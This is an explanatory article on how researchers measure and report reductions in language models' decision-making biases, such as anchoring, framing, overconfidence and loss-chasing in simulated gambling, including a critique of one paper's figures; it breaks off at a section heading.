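# Measuring reductions in the decision-making biases of language models

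## What does it mean to reduce a model's bias by a percentage?

A cognitive bias is an error of judgement that repeatedly pushes answers in the same direction. Psychologists have studied such errors in people since the 1970s. People guess higher after hearing an irrelevant high number (anchoring), choose differently when the same outcome is presented as a gain or as a loss (framing), and are more confident in their answers than their accuracy justifies (overconfidence). Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that people wrote, and many show similar patterns when researchers ask them the same questions. Banks and other firms now use LLMs in financial advice and risk assessment, so researchers measure these biases and try to reduce them.

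Researchers in this field often report results as percentages. For example, an added instruction or extra training might reduce a bias by 18.7% or 24.3%. Calculating such a figure usually takes several subtractions and one division, and a reader who does not know which quantities were used cannot tell whether the change was large, small or in the wrong direction.

### One scenario, two versions

The basic method is a behavioural evaluation, in which researchers judge a model only by its answers. They write a scenario, a short description of a decision, and send it to the model as a prompt. They score the model's choice against some standard of good judgement. Then they make a change, called the intervention, and score the model again. The intervention can be an extra sentence in the prompt, further training, or an edit to the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing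 an answer.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) presents 30,000 tests of this kind, built from 200 management scenarios. In one test, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who has to allocate a budget for promoting a new service on social media, choosing one of eleven levels from 0% to 100%. A second version of the prompt is identical except that the model first has to consider whether it intends to allocate more than 87%, an arbitrary figure with no bearing on the budget.

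Nobody knows the right budget here. Thirty percent might be sensible, and so might sixty. But a sound decision-maker would give the same answer with and without the 87, so researchers can measure the bias as the gap between the two answers. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model every test item twice, once with the trigger for the bias and once without, and always compares the two conditions to measure bias. In its judgement scenarios, the trigger moved the average answer by 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 0–100 scale, depending on which of three models from 2024 was tested.

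Even a question with a textbook answer often has to be asked in two versions to measure a bias. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave a classic problem to twelve older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In one version, a person has just received $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the other, the person has received $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. The possible final sums are the same in both versions, so the bias shows only when the two choices are compared. Most people take the sure option in the first version and gamble in the second. The researchers labelled a model's answers "human-like" if they followed that pattern, "rational" if the model took the sure option both times, and "other" if it did anything else.

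One run, meaning one generated answer, is also weak evidence of a model's bias. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word or word fragment from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. At higher temperatures unlikely candidates come up more often, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one. Bini and colleagues collected 100 runs per question at a temperature of 0.5 and treated each as a separate participant. Other researchers set the temperature to zero to get the same answer every time. That mostly works, but Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) point out in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* that a graphics processor rounds its arithmetic differently depending on how many prompts it handles at once, and the tiny differences can occasionally change which candidate ranks first.

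### A difference between two differences

If the bias is a difference, then the effect of an intervention is a difference between two differences. For example, suppose researchers run the budget scenario many times in each of four conditions, or arms, and average the answers in each arm.

| | No anchor | Anchor of 87 | Anchoring shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Prompt with a warning about anchoring | 48 | 63 | 15 |

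The bias score is the last column: the anchor pulls the answer up by 20 points under the ordinary prompt and by 15 points with the warning. Call the score before the intervention B₀ and the score after it B₁. The ordinary prompt is the baseline, the condition with which the researchers compare the result. There are two common ways to state the change:

- absolute reduction = B₀ − B₁ = 20 − 15 = 5 points
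- relative reduction = 1 − B₁/B₀ = 1 − 15/20 = 25%

The warning lowered the anchored answer by 7 points, from 70 to 63. It also lowered the unanchored answer by 2 points, so 2 of the 7 points have nothing to do with the anchor. Subtracting the unanchored answer from the anchored one in each row removes this general effect.

Not every study has all four arms. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 scenarios from the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues, with ten runs per condition at a temperature of 1.0. The score is

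s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

where μ_T is the average option the model chose with the trigger, μ_C the average without it, and n the number of options. The factor k is +1 or −1, so that a positive score always means movement in the direction known from people. Anchoring came out at +0.163, or roughly 16 points on a 0–100 scale. Kraishan then added an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering, and the score dropped by 0.015. That is an absolute reduction of about 1.5 points and a relative reduction of about 9%.

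Both of those scores use the same unanchored answers, which came from the prompt without the extra instruction. So μ_C cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, leaving only the change in the anchored answers. In the invented table, reusing the unanchored answers this way would give a fall from 20 to 13, a reduction of 35%, whereas the full comparison gives 25%. We can't tell from this design whether restating the numbers would also have shifted Kraishan's unanchored answers.

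There is also the matter of chance. A repeat of the experiment would not give exactly 0.015 again, so Kraishan reports a 95% confidence interval, running from a drop of 0.026 to a drop of 0.004. Over many repeated studies, intervals computed this way should contain the true value about 95% of the time. This one excludes zero, which sounds encouraging. But it treats combinations of models and settings as separate evidence, when all of them answered the same five anchoring scenarios. With the five scenarios as the unit, the evidence fell just short of the usual threshold, and Kraishan calls the effect "directional rather than established". (An interval for the 9% would need more care still, since the 0.163 underneath it is an estimate too.)

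### Percent and percentage points

When the bias score is itself a percentage, absolute and relative reductions are easy to confuse. A fall from 50% to 36% is an absolute reduction of 14 percentage points (50 − 36) and a relative reduction of 28% (14 ÷ 50).

Those numbers are close to a real case. Huang and colleagues edited the activations of two models while the models answered, a technique called steering, and report a 26–32% reduction in bias score. This score is the share of responses that count as biased, and the researchers set the unsteered level at 0.5. If the percentage is relative to that level, a typical reduction of 28% is a fall of about 14 percentage points. The 2.7- to 7.7-point shifts in the same study are a separate measure, so they did not necessarily shrink by 28%. The share of biased answers can fall while the remaining biased answers are as far off as before.

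Bini and colleagues write that Gemini models were "22.9% less likely" than GPT models to give a rational response to questions about preferences. Their regression estimates a change in probability, so the figure is in percentage points. If the GPT models had answered rationally 50% of the time, a rate 22.9 percentage points lower would put the Gemini models at 27.1%, whereas a rate 22.9% lower in relative terms would put them at 38.6%. Their main intervention, an instruction to think like a rational investor, raised rational responses to those questions by "4.3%", which is also in percentage points.

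### Small baselines

The relative reduction has no units, so it is the same whether a researcher records anchoring as 0.163 or as 16.3 points, and it seems to allow comparison between tests that use different scales. But it does not show how large the bias was. A fall from 40 points to 20 and a fall from 2 points to 1 are both 50% reductions, though few people making a budget would notice the second. If the model showed no bias to begin with, B₀ is zero and the ratio is undefined.

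Baselines near zero are nearly as awkward, and they do occur. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for factual quantities after showing them a random number either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. The anchoring index is

[ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

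so 0 means that the anchors made no difference and 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors did. The intervention was to request five weighted estimates in place of one and average them. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the index fell from 0.946 to 0.338, a relative reduction of 64%. In gpt-oss-120b it rose from 0.039 to 0.197, which by the same formula is an increase of 405%.

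In absolute terms, the harm in the second model is about a quarter as large as the benefit in the first (a rise of 0.158 against a fall of 0.608), although the percentages make it look several times as large. Jhang had also decided in advance that differences below 0.10 on this index were too small to matter. Since gpt-oss-120b started at 0.039, even a 100% reduction would have been trivial. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which are much newer models, also had small average indices before any intervention. If this becomes normal, relative reductions in anchoring will tend to become less stable as models improve.

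### Past zero

A share of biased answers cannot fall below 0%, so its relative reduction cannot exceed 100%, but a signed score can become negative and give a larger figure. If an anchoring shift goes from +20 points to −5, the formula gives 1 − (−5/20), or a 125% reduction. The model has overcorrected and now answers lower after a high anchor than it would have without one. Ignoring the sign, the shift shrank from 20 points to 5, and reporting this as a 75% reduction is less misleading. A shift that went from +20 to −20 would count as a 200% reduction by the formula, even though the model would be exactly as sensitive to the anchor as before.

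In a real example, Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, a model from 2025, twelve months of past returns for companies in the S&P 500 share index, without names or dates, and asked for the next month's return. For every extra percentage point a stock had gained in the latest month, the model's forecast rose by 0.394 of a point. The model was extrapolating, meaning that it projected recent trends forward. Adding a paragraph that warned against extrapolation lowered the figure to 0.234, a relative reduction of 41%. Telling the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor raised the figure slightly, to 0.430. Further training on actual returns brought it to −0.120, which is a 130% reduction under the formula.

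Whether that is overcorrection depends on what the coefficient should be, which is probably not zero. Real stocks in the same period tended to reverse a little, with a coefficient of −0.048. Measured against that value, the model's error fell from 0.442 to 0.072, a reduction of 84%. The retrained model does overshoot, but by much less than the original model missed in the other direction. However, −0.048 is also an estimate. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.10 to just above zero, and the reduction falls from about 96% to about 70% as the standard moves from the lower end to the upper end. Gao and colleagues avoid this difficulty in a second experiment, where they generated the number series themselves and so knew what a correct forecaster would do.

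Some scores are below zero before anyone intervenes. Kraishan's average for framing was −0.336, so the models reacted more strongly to the framing of a choice than to anchors, but in the opposite direction from people. "Lower" is ambiguous for a negative score, because it could mean closer to zero or further below it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 wrote more reasoning before answering, their average signed scores across all six biases in the study fell further below zero, but the size of the shifts, ignoring sign, did not fall. Someone who plotted only the signed scores could mistake their fall for a reduction in bias.

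An average of zero can mislead too, because shifts in opposite directions cancel. Malberg and colleagues included a simulated chooser that picked options at random. Its signed scores averaged about zero on the biases they tested, but the average size of its shifts, regardless of direction, was 0.54, larger than for any of the 20 language models.

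## Why can one result be reported as 19%, 33% or 48%?

A relative reduction is calculated from two numbers, and most papers offer many possible pairs because they contain several bias scores and several models. In *Mitigating Gambling-Like Risk-Taking Behaviors in Large Language Models*, Du (2025) trained models to behave less like problem gamblers. The abstract reports an 18.7% reduction in overconfidence and a 24.3% reduction in loss-chasing (taking more risk because of a previous loss). The results section reports 33.3% and 52.4% for the same two biases. With another baseline from the results table, the reductions would be 47.7% and 63.4%.

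### The training and the tests

Du calls the training method Risk-Aware Response Generation (RARG) and seems to have applied it to LLaMA 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. It has four parts:

- Loss-averse training multiplies the penalty for incorrect answers, typically by 2.25. Du takes this ratio from research on how much more people mind a loss than they enjoy an equal gain.
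- An added component estimates the model's confidence from its internal state and from separate estimates of uncertainty and risk.
- An "anti-chasing" mechanism keeps a record of the model's errors. After recent errors it lowers the permitted level of risk, generates several candidate answers, discards those above the limit and returns the best of the rest.
- Probability training penalises the model when its probability estimates differ from the true probabilities.

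The tests are adapted from psychological experiments. One is the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player repeatedly draws cards from four decks and must learn which ones pay off in the long run. According to *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), researchers usually score players by how far their choices shift from the two bad decks to the two good ones. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) kept the four decks when comparing language models with people. Du replaced the decks with "response strategies" that differ in risk and reward, but did not report the payoffs or the number of rounds.

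In the other tasks, the models estimate probabilities, give confidence intervals for factual questions, and answer again after negative feedback. Du checks whether the new answer is riskier. The Gambling Tendency Score is meant to combine four biases in one number.

### Six reductions from one trained model

Du compares the largest trained model, RARG-70B, with GPT-4 and LLaMA 2-70B, the untreated model of the same size. "70B" means 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The last two columns below are recalculated from Du's scores.

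| Bias score | GPT-4 | LLaMA 2-70B | RARG-70B | Reduction from GPT-4 | Reduction from LLaMA 2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.234 | 0.298 | 0.156 | 33.3% | 47.7% |
| Loss-chasing | 0.187 | 0.243 | 0.089 | 52.4% | 63.4% |
| Composite | 0.289 | 0.321 | 0.234 | 19.0% | 27.1% |

The 19% figure is the fall in the composite from GPT-4's level, 33% is the fall in overconfidence from GPT-4's level, and 48% is the fall in overconfidence from LLaMA 2-70B's level. All three are calculated correctly, but the comparison with LLaMA 2-70B is closer to a before-and-after measurement, because GPT-4 is another company's model and never received the training. Du used GPT-4 because it was the best of the untreated models, and this choice makes all three reductions smaller.

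The abstract is harder to explain because Du gives 18.7% there as the reduction in overconfidence, but in the results and conclusion as the reduction in the composite score. The reduction calculated from the printed composite scores is 19.0%. An actual reduction of 18.7% (from 0.2885 to 0.2345, for example) is only just possible, if both scores were rounded in the right direction. Overconfidence fell by much more than 18.7% against either baseline.

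No pair of loss-chasing scores in the tables gives a reduction of 24.3%. The nearest result is 23.0%, the gap between the two untreated models, which has nothing to do with the training. However, the untreated models' loss-chasing scores were 0.187 for GPT-4 and 0.243 for LLaMA 2-70B, which are 18.7% and 24.3% when written as percentages. These scores measure loss-chasing before any treatment, not how much the treatment reduced it. Perhaps someone copied the wrong numbers into the abstract, or the abstract dates from an earlier set of results, or the match is a coincidence. Both figures in the abstract are smaller than the reductions in the table, so the discrepancy doesn't make the method look better.

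Disagreements of this kind are fairly common. *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2017) collected 17 studies of biomedical research and found a median inconsistency of 39%, although most of those studies compared conference abstracts with papers published later. One survey in the collection, of 400 articles in psychology journals, is a closer parallel. It found that about 13% of the abstracts contradicted the article or included something missing from it.

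### A composite with unknown weights

Du defines the composite as a weighted sum:

composite = α × overconfidence + β × loss-chasing + γ × probability misjudgement + δ × risk-reward miscalibration

Probability misjudgement is the average gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Risk-reward miscalibration is how often the model picks a risky option when a cautious one has the higher expected utility. Du does not give the four weights, or the scores for the last two components.

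The choice of weights affects the result even with only two components. If overconfidence and loss-chasing count equally, their weighted sum falls by 41.8% from GPT-4 to RARG-70B. The reduction is 34.9% if overconfidence gets nine-tenths of the weight, and 50.1% if loss-chasing does. All of these are reductions because both components fell, but a researcher free to choose the weights after seeing the results could report anything between 33.3% and 52.4%. The choice of units also affects the result. A component recorded on a scale from 0 to 100 would dominate the sum if the others were recorded from 0 to 1, unless its weight were very small.

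When a composite is a sum with positive weights, its relative reduction is an average of the relative reductions in its components, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. Du's composite fell by 19.0%, less than either published component, so the two unpublished components together must have fallen by less than 19% or risen.

That is possible, but Du's other results suggest otherwise. Accuracy on probability questions rose from 0.712 for GPT-4 to 0.801. If accuracy here means one minus the average error, the error fell by 30.9%. In the Iowa task, the share of non-optimal choices fell from 32.7% to 21.6%, a relative reduction of 33.9%. If these two measures are the missing components, all four components fell by more than 30%, and no set of positive weights could produce a 19% reduction. They may well not be, but then the composite contains something that improved much less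 than anything in the tables.

### Formulas that do not fit the scores

For overconfidence, Du's formula is the average over all questions of

max(0, c − 1/u)

where c is the model's stated confidence and u is the true uncertainty of the question. Du does not give a scale for u. If it runs from 0 to 1, as confidence does, then 1/u is never less than 1, while c is never more than 1. Take a model that is 90% confident on a question with an uncertainty of 0.4. The inverse of 0.4 is 2.5, the difference is −1.6, and the formula returns zero. It returns zero for every other combination too, so a wildly overconfident model would get a perfect score.

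The scores in the table run from 0.156 to 0.298, so Du must have calculated them differently or used another scale for uncertainty. The formula should probably contain 1 − u instead of 1/u, which would give 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 in the example. But the models had to give confidence intervals, and scoring those requires yet another calculation.

Mistakes in formulas are common in this literature. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective errors in 2,500 published AI papers. GPT-5 flagged an average of 4.7 per paper, just over half of them in the mathematics. Human experts checked a sample of 316 flagged errors and confirmed 83%. Most of the errors were minor. The error in Du's formula matters more, because the formula is the only exact definition of what fell by 33.3%.

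The loss-chasing score is ambiguous because Du defines it as the average change in risk from one answer to the next after an error, but labels its column in the table a "rate". A score of 0.187 could mean that risk rose by 0.187 on average after an error, or that the model took more risk after 18.7% of its errors. If the score halved, it would therefore be unclear whether the model was raising its risk by less or doing so less often.

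Both readings depend on how risk is defined, and Du gives two definitions. One comes from finance and combines two measures of how large a loss could be. The other, meant for text, is a weighted sum of "factual risk", "controversy risk" and "uncertainty risk". Du again omits the weights, and doesn't explain how an answer receives its three ratings. If most of the weight were on controversy, a model could lower its risk by avoiding contentious subjects while making as many factual errors as before.

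During training, the anti-chasing mechanism discards answers whose risk is too high after recent errors. The loss-chasing test then measures the risk of answers after errors. If Du used the same risk score for both, the filter's design accounts for a large part of the 52.4%. The result would then show that the filter works, but showing that the model's judgement had changed would require a separate measure of risk.

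Du also counts a higher loss aversion coefficient as an improvement. The coefficient is the weight a decision-maker gives to a loss relative to an equal gain. It rose from 1.34 in GPT-4 to 1.89 in RARG-70B, which Du describes as "closer to human norms". Whether it is closer depends on which human estimate is used. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) cites three analyses of human experiments, with estimates of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. RARG-70B's 1.89 is close to the first, but GPT-4's 1.34 was already close to the second. The measurement also depends on the task. GPT-3.5 was more loss-averse than GPT-4 in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), but Du found the opposite.

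### What a second team would need

To repeat the experiment, other researchers would need several things that Du does not provide:

- the number of scenarios in each task, and the number of runs per scenario
- confidence intervals for the main results, without which nobody can say how precise the 52.4% is
- the training data, and whether the test scenarios were separate from the ones used in training
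- a comparison model trained on the same data without the four active parts.

The third item matters because Du trained the models on scenarios "designed to trigger gambling-like behaviors". If the test scenarios closely resembled the training scenarios, the models may have learned what to do in those situations without becoming more careful elsewhere.

Du posted the seven-page paper on 25 June 2025. By February 2026 its listing showed no revision or link to code. The acknowledgements still contain a placeholder for funding sources, so the text may be a draft, which would help explain some of its slips. No replication or published reply seems to exist. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) cites Du's paper as earlier work but does not test its training method. Its own experiments, in which each of six models played 3,200 slot-machine games,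 are much easier to check because the paper gives a formula for each gambling indicator and reports intervals, and the code has been released.

### If the measurements are sound

If Du's scores are accurate and only the description is faulty, the tables show a fairly consistent result. At each of the three sizes, the trained model has a lower composite score than the untreated LLaMA 2 model: 25.1% lower at 7 billion parameters, 27.2% at 13 billion and 27.1% at 70 billion. Risk estimates and probability judgements also improve at every size. The trained models do only slightly worse on general tests: they score between 0.8 and 1.6 points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 0.6 or 0.7 points lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. For overconfidence and loss-chasing, the only evidence comes from the 70-billion-parameter model.

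This would be good evidence that the whole package lowers these scores in LLaMA 2 models, but much weaker evidence about why. Additional training on cautious answers might have had the same effect without any loss aversion or anti-chasing mechanism, and only testing the missing comparison model could rule that out.

Du reports an ablation, an experiment that measures what each part of an intervention contributes. It starts with the untreated 13-billion-parameter model and adds one part at a time. The composite falls from 0.367 to 0.334 with loss-averse training, to 0.312 with the confidence component, to 0.289 with the anti-chasing mechanism and to 0.267 with probability training. Du names the anti-chasing mechanism and probability training as the largest contributors, but loss-averse training lowers the composite most, by 0.033 compared with 0.022 or 0.023 for each of the others. Probability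 training does give the largest gain in probability accuracy.

Du also concludes that the parts reinforce one another, so that their combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. The ablation cannot show this because loss-averse training was the only part tested alone. The four steps necessarily add up to the total fall of 0.100, since each one starts where the previous one ended. To test for reinforcement, Du would have had to train a separate model with each part alone and compare the sum of those four reductions with the reduction from the full package.

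## How is loss-chasing measured, and what can imitate it?

Some experiments have found that people take more risk after losing money, and others that they take less. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, explained the disagreement with the finding that people took more risk after paper losses and less after realized ones. A paper loss exists only as a lower balance, such as when a share the owner still holds falls in price. A loss is realized when money changes hands.

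In his first experiment, people made four bets in a row, each with a one-in-six chance of paying seven times the stake. After the third bet, half of them handed their losses to the experimenter in cash, while the others only saw their balance. Among people who had lost so far, those who only saw their balance then raised their bets by 23 cents on average, and those who had paid lowered theirs by 15 cents, a gap of 38 cents.

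The human pattern is less settled than this suggests. *Closing a mental account* (Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2020) repeated the experiment with a larger sample and found a gap of 16 cents (95% confidence interval −4 to 34). People again bet less after paying their losses, but they barely bet more after a paper loss. The effect disappeared in two further experiments that removed the lottery's rare large prize. Whether a model chases losses "like a human" therefore depends on which game the humans played.

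The result also depends on what counts as chasing. *Winning and losing in online gambling* (Chen, Doekemeijer and colleagues, 2022) analysed more than 10 million rounds of a commercial dice game, comparing whether players stopped, how much they staked and how fast they played after losses and after wins. Players were more likely to stop after a loss than after a win, and they raised their stakes after wins. Only their faster play after losses fitted the usual picture of chasing.

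*An Empirical Attempt to Operationalize Chasing Losses in Gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) tested five measures of loss-chasing on 16,771 customers of an online casino. One measure, whether bets grew during a session, averaged close to zero for both low-risk and high-risk players. Another, the share of sessions with more than one deposit, was 5% for low-risk players and 18% for high-risk players. Some of that difference may come from how the casino rates risk, since its rating partly reflects spending and failed deposits. Any report of a change in "loss-chasing", such as Du's for a trained model, relies on a choice among several such measures.

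### A slot machine for language models

Lee and colleagues set up the largest test of this kind for language models. Their slot machine pays three times the stake 30% of the time, so each dollar bet returns 90 cents on average and the best decision is not to play. The model starts with $100 and plays until it stops or goes bankrupt. Every bet is $10 in the fixed arm, while in the variable arm the model chooses a bet from $5 to $100 each round.

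The prompt can also include any combination of five additions: an instruction to the model to set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint at a hidden pattern, the payout, and the win rate. This gives 32 prompts and, with the two betting arms, 64 conditions. Six models each played 50 games per condition.

Three indicators describe the betting. All of them use the ratio r, which is the bet divided by the current balance:

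- betting aggression = the average of r over all rounds, with r capped at 1
- loss chasing = the average of max(0, (r_next − r) / r) over rounds that ended in a loss and were followed by another bet
- extreme betting = the share of rounds in which r is at least 0.5

For example, a model that bets $20 out of $100 has a ratio of 0.2. If it loses and then bets $40 out of the remaining $80, the ratio rises to 0.5, and this round enters the loss-chasing average as (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.2, or 150%. Because of the "max" in the formula, a fall in the ratio counts as zero.

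Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its bets. Each percentage below comes from 1,600 games.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, variable bets | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 21.3 (19.4 to 23.4) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 6.3 (5.2 to 7.6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 44.9 (42.3 to 47.5) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 20.5 (18.6 to 22.5) |
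| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 71.9 (69.6 to 74.0) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 5.4 (4.4 to 6.7) |

The ratio also rose after a single loss, by 58% on average under variable betting and by 10% under fixed betting. After a single win, it rose by 28% under variable betting but could not rise under fixed betting. Lee and colleagues conclude that letting the models choose their bets amplifies their reactions to both wins and losses.

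### What a gambler who ignores losses would score

The 10% rise under fixed betting comes from the shrinking balance, since the model could not choose the size of the bet. A $10 bet is 10% of $100, but after a $10 loss the same bet is 11.1% of the remaining $90, which raises the ratio of bet to balance by a ninth.

This is a mechanical artefact, and it grows with the stake. If a gambler repeats the same dollar bet after a loss, the ratio of bet to balance rises by r / (1 − r), where r is the ratio before the loss. That is 11% for a bet of one-tenth of the balance, 43% for three-tenths and 100% for half. Models that chose their own bets usually bet more than $10, so subtracting the 10% seen in the fixed arm would not remove the artefact from the variable arm.

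The shrinking balance could plausibly account for a large part of the 58%, because the same bet is a larger share of the balance after a loss. Betting aggression was 0.19 higher in the variable arm than in the fixed arm, where it must have been near 0.1, so the average variable bet was roughly 30% of the balance. Repeating such a bet after a loss would raise the ratio of bet to balance by about 43%. This estimate is rough because games that ended on a very large first bet raise the average but contribute nothing to the measure of behaviour after a loss.

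Lee and colleagues know about the problem and fairly describe the indicator as a measure of exposure to risk after a loss. They also check it against an analysis of winning and losing streaks, but that analysis uses the same ratio and so has the same artefact.

Random variation also produces a positive score. Suppose a gambler flips a coin before every round and bets 10% of the balance on heads and 20% on tails. This gambler pays no attention to wins or losses. After a loss there are four equally likely cases:

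- 10% followed by 10%: no change
- 10% followed by 20%: a rise of 100%
- 20% followed by 10%: a fall of 50%, which counts as zero
- 20% followed by 20%: no change

The average is 25%, so the indicator shows considerable loss-chasing where there is none. Counting the fall as −50% would only lower the average to 12.5%, because doubling a bet is a rise of 100%, whereas returning to the original bet is a fall of only 50%. Using the logarithm of the ratio of the new bet to the old one makes the two steps equal in size and opposite in sign, which brings the average to zero.

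Now suppose that an intervention makes the coin-flipper bet exactly 15% every time. The score drops from 25% to zero, a "100% reduction" in loss-chasing. The average bet is still 15% of the balance and the gambler still ignores losses. All that has changed is the randomness. An instruction that merely makes a model's bets more consistent could have the same effect, and so could a lower temperature. (Lee and colleagues did test LLaMA at four temperatures and found a stable difference in bankruptcy between the two arms, but that check does not cover the loss-chasing score.)

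Simulated gamblers like these are null agents, decision-makers built without the bias. They show what score a test gives an unbiased agent. The table compares three of them with a gambler who chases losses. All four start with $100, and the figures describe the second bet.

| Gambler | Loss-chasing score after a loss | Same formula after a win | Average change in the bet after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
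| Always bets $10 | 11.1% | 0% | $0 |
| Bets 10% or 20% of the balance by coin flip | 25% | 25% | −$2.25 |
| Always bets 15% of the balance | 0% | 0% | −$2.25 |
| Bets $10, then $20 after a loss | 122% | 0% | +$10 |

Measuring bets in dollars avoids this problem, but it makes the two gamblers who bet a share of their balance seem cautious after losing, when they bet less only because they have less. Zhang, Imas and Clark (2024), in *A Clean Slate*, met the same difficulty in an experiment with 689 human gamblers. They had people bet between 10% and 90% of their balance, because a falling balance limits dollar bets, and measured the change from one bet to the next, because bets also drift over a game. They tested whether cashing out of one gambling website and moving to another reduces chasing. After cashing out, people without gambling problems bet 6.9 percentage points less of their balance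 than a comparison group (95% interval 1.0 to 12.8). There was no clear effect in people with gambling problems, although the data did not show that the effect differed between people with and without gambling problems.

Zhang and colleagues compared two groups that played the same game, only one of which cashed out, so they did not need any of their measures to be zero for a gambler without the bias. Comparing groups removes an artefact if it is equally large in both. Tests of an intervention often don't meet this condition, because the intervention may change the size of the bets and therefore the size of the artefact.

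Subtracting the rise after a win from the rise after a loss helps correct for random variation. The coin-flipper then scores 25 − 25 = 0, but the gambler who always bets $10 still scores 11.1. The models score 30 points under variable betting and 10 under fixed betting. The 20-point difference could reflect loss-chasing, larger bets or both. To separate them, researchers could give a null agent the same typical bets as the model, run it through the same games and report how far the model's score exceeds the agent's.

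Some evidence suggests that the models did more than bet at random. Lee and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for phrases about winning money back. After losses, these phrases were between 4.8 and 17.7 points more common under variable betting in five of the six models. But the search only matches words, and nobody checked its results by hand. A search for "recover" counts one of the paper's own examples as chasing, even though GPT-4.1-mini wrote that it might be "tempted to increase the bet to recover losses faster" and then warned against doing so.

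### Chasing losses or just playing on

Bankruptcy is a poor measure of loss-chasing, though it seems more solid than a ratio because a model either runs out of money or doesn't. With $10 bets, a model needs at least ten losses to go bankrupt, and the chance of losing the first ten rounds is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. GPT-4o-mini played fewer than two rounds on average in the fixed arm, so its bankruptcy rate of zero is hardly surprising. In the variable arm, a model can go bankrupt in one round by betting everything. Of Gemini's 769 bankruptcies there, 320 came from a single large first bet, when there was no earlier loss to chase.

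To separate the freedom to choose from the larger permitted bets, Lee and colleagues ran a control with equal maximums. The fixed arm bet the full maximum every round and the variable arm could bet anything up to it. Averaged over GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini, the variable arm still went bankrupt more often:

| Maximum bet | Extra bankruptcies in the variable arm, in points (95% interval) |
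|---|---|
| $10 | 7.3 (2.0 to 12.7) |
| $30 | 37.3 (29.3 to 45.3) |
| $50 | 22.0 (12.0 to 31.3) |
| $70 | 45.3 (36.0 to 54.0) |

This rules out the simplest explanation, that the models went bankrupt only because they were allowed to bet more. But it does so for an unusual prompt that included all five additions. Under the basic prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt in either arm.

The arms also differed in how much the models played. GPT-4o-mini placed a bet in only 36% of games in the fixed arm, where it had to bet $70 or nothing, and never bet again after a first loss. In the variable arm, where it could bet any amount up to $70, it played every game and always bet again after a first loss. Gemini is a better test because it played all 50 games in both arms with the same $70 limit. It went bankrupt in 20% of fixed games and 62% of variable games, but in the variable arm it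 also played about twice as many rounds (5.9 against 2.9) and bet more in total ($282 per game against $188).

Lee and colleagues therefore also compared the arms at equal total stakes. They counted only bankruptcies that happened before the total bet in a game reached a given amount, and tried six amounts in each of four combinations of model and prompt. The variable arm had a higher bankruptcy rate in all 24 comparisons, by 3.7 to 14.0 percentage points at the lowest amount, $100. The researchers rely on the consistent direction of these differences because the intervals for individual comparisons overlap, with 50 games per arm, and because they chose the amounts after seeing the data.

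Another experiment gave LLaMA one more freedom at a time. The second condition had 200 games and the others 100 each.

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Placed any bet | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 every round | 2% | 61% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model picks one bet, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | 87% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $70 | 85% | 97% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
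| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $100 | 80% | 96% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

Almost all of the increase appears when the model can choose a new bet each round. Lee and colleagues infer that variable betting causes bankruptcies because it lets the model choose its bet after a loss, which is when loss-chasing happens.

The last two columns suggest another explanation for the bankruptcies, which is that LLaMA played for longer. It played about 16 rounds when it could revise its bet, instead of two, and anyone who keeps playing a losing game with bets this large will probably go bankrupt. Consider a null agent that bets $30 every round (or its last $10, if that is all it has) and leaves after 16 rounds if it still has money. This agent never raises its bet, but it goes bankrupt in about 64% of games. LLaMA's rate was higher, at 85%, but some of its games must have lasted longer than 16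 rounds, and a null agent that played longer would also go bankrupt more often.

Chen and colleagues count continuing to play as a form of chasing only if players are more inclined to continue after a loss than after a win. A model that bets again after 100% of its first losses might also bet again after 100% of its wins. The experiment shows convincingly that the freedom to revise bets keeps LLaMA playing, but we would need the same figures for wins to tell whether losses have any effect.

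### Which games and replies count

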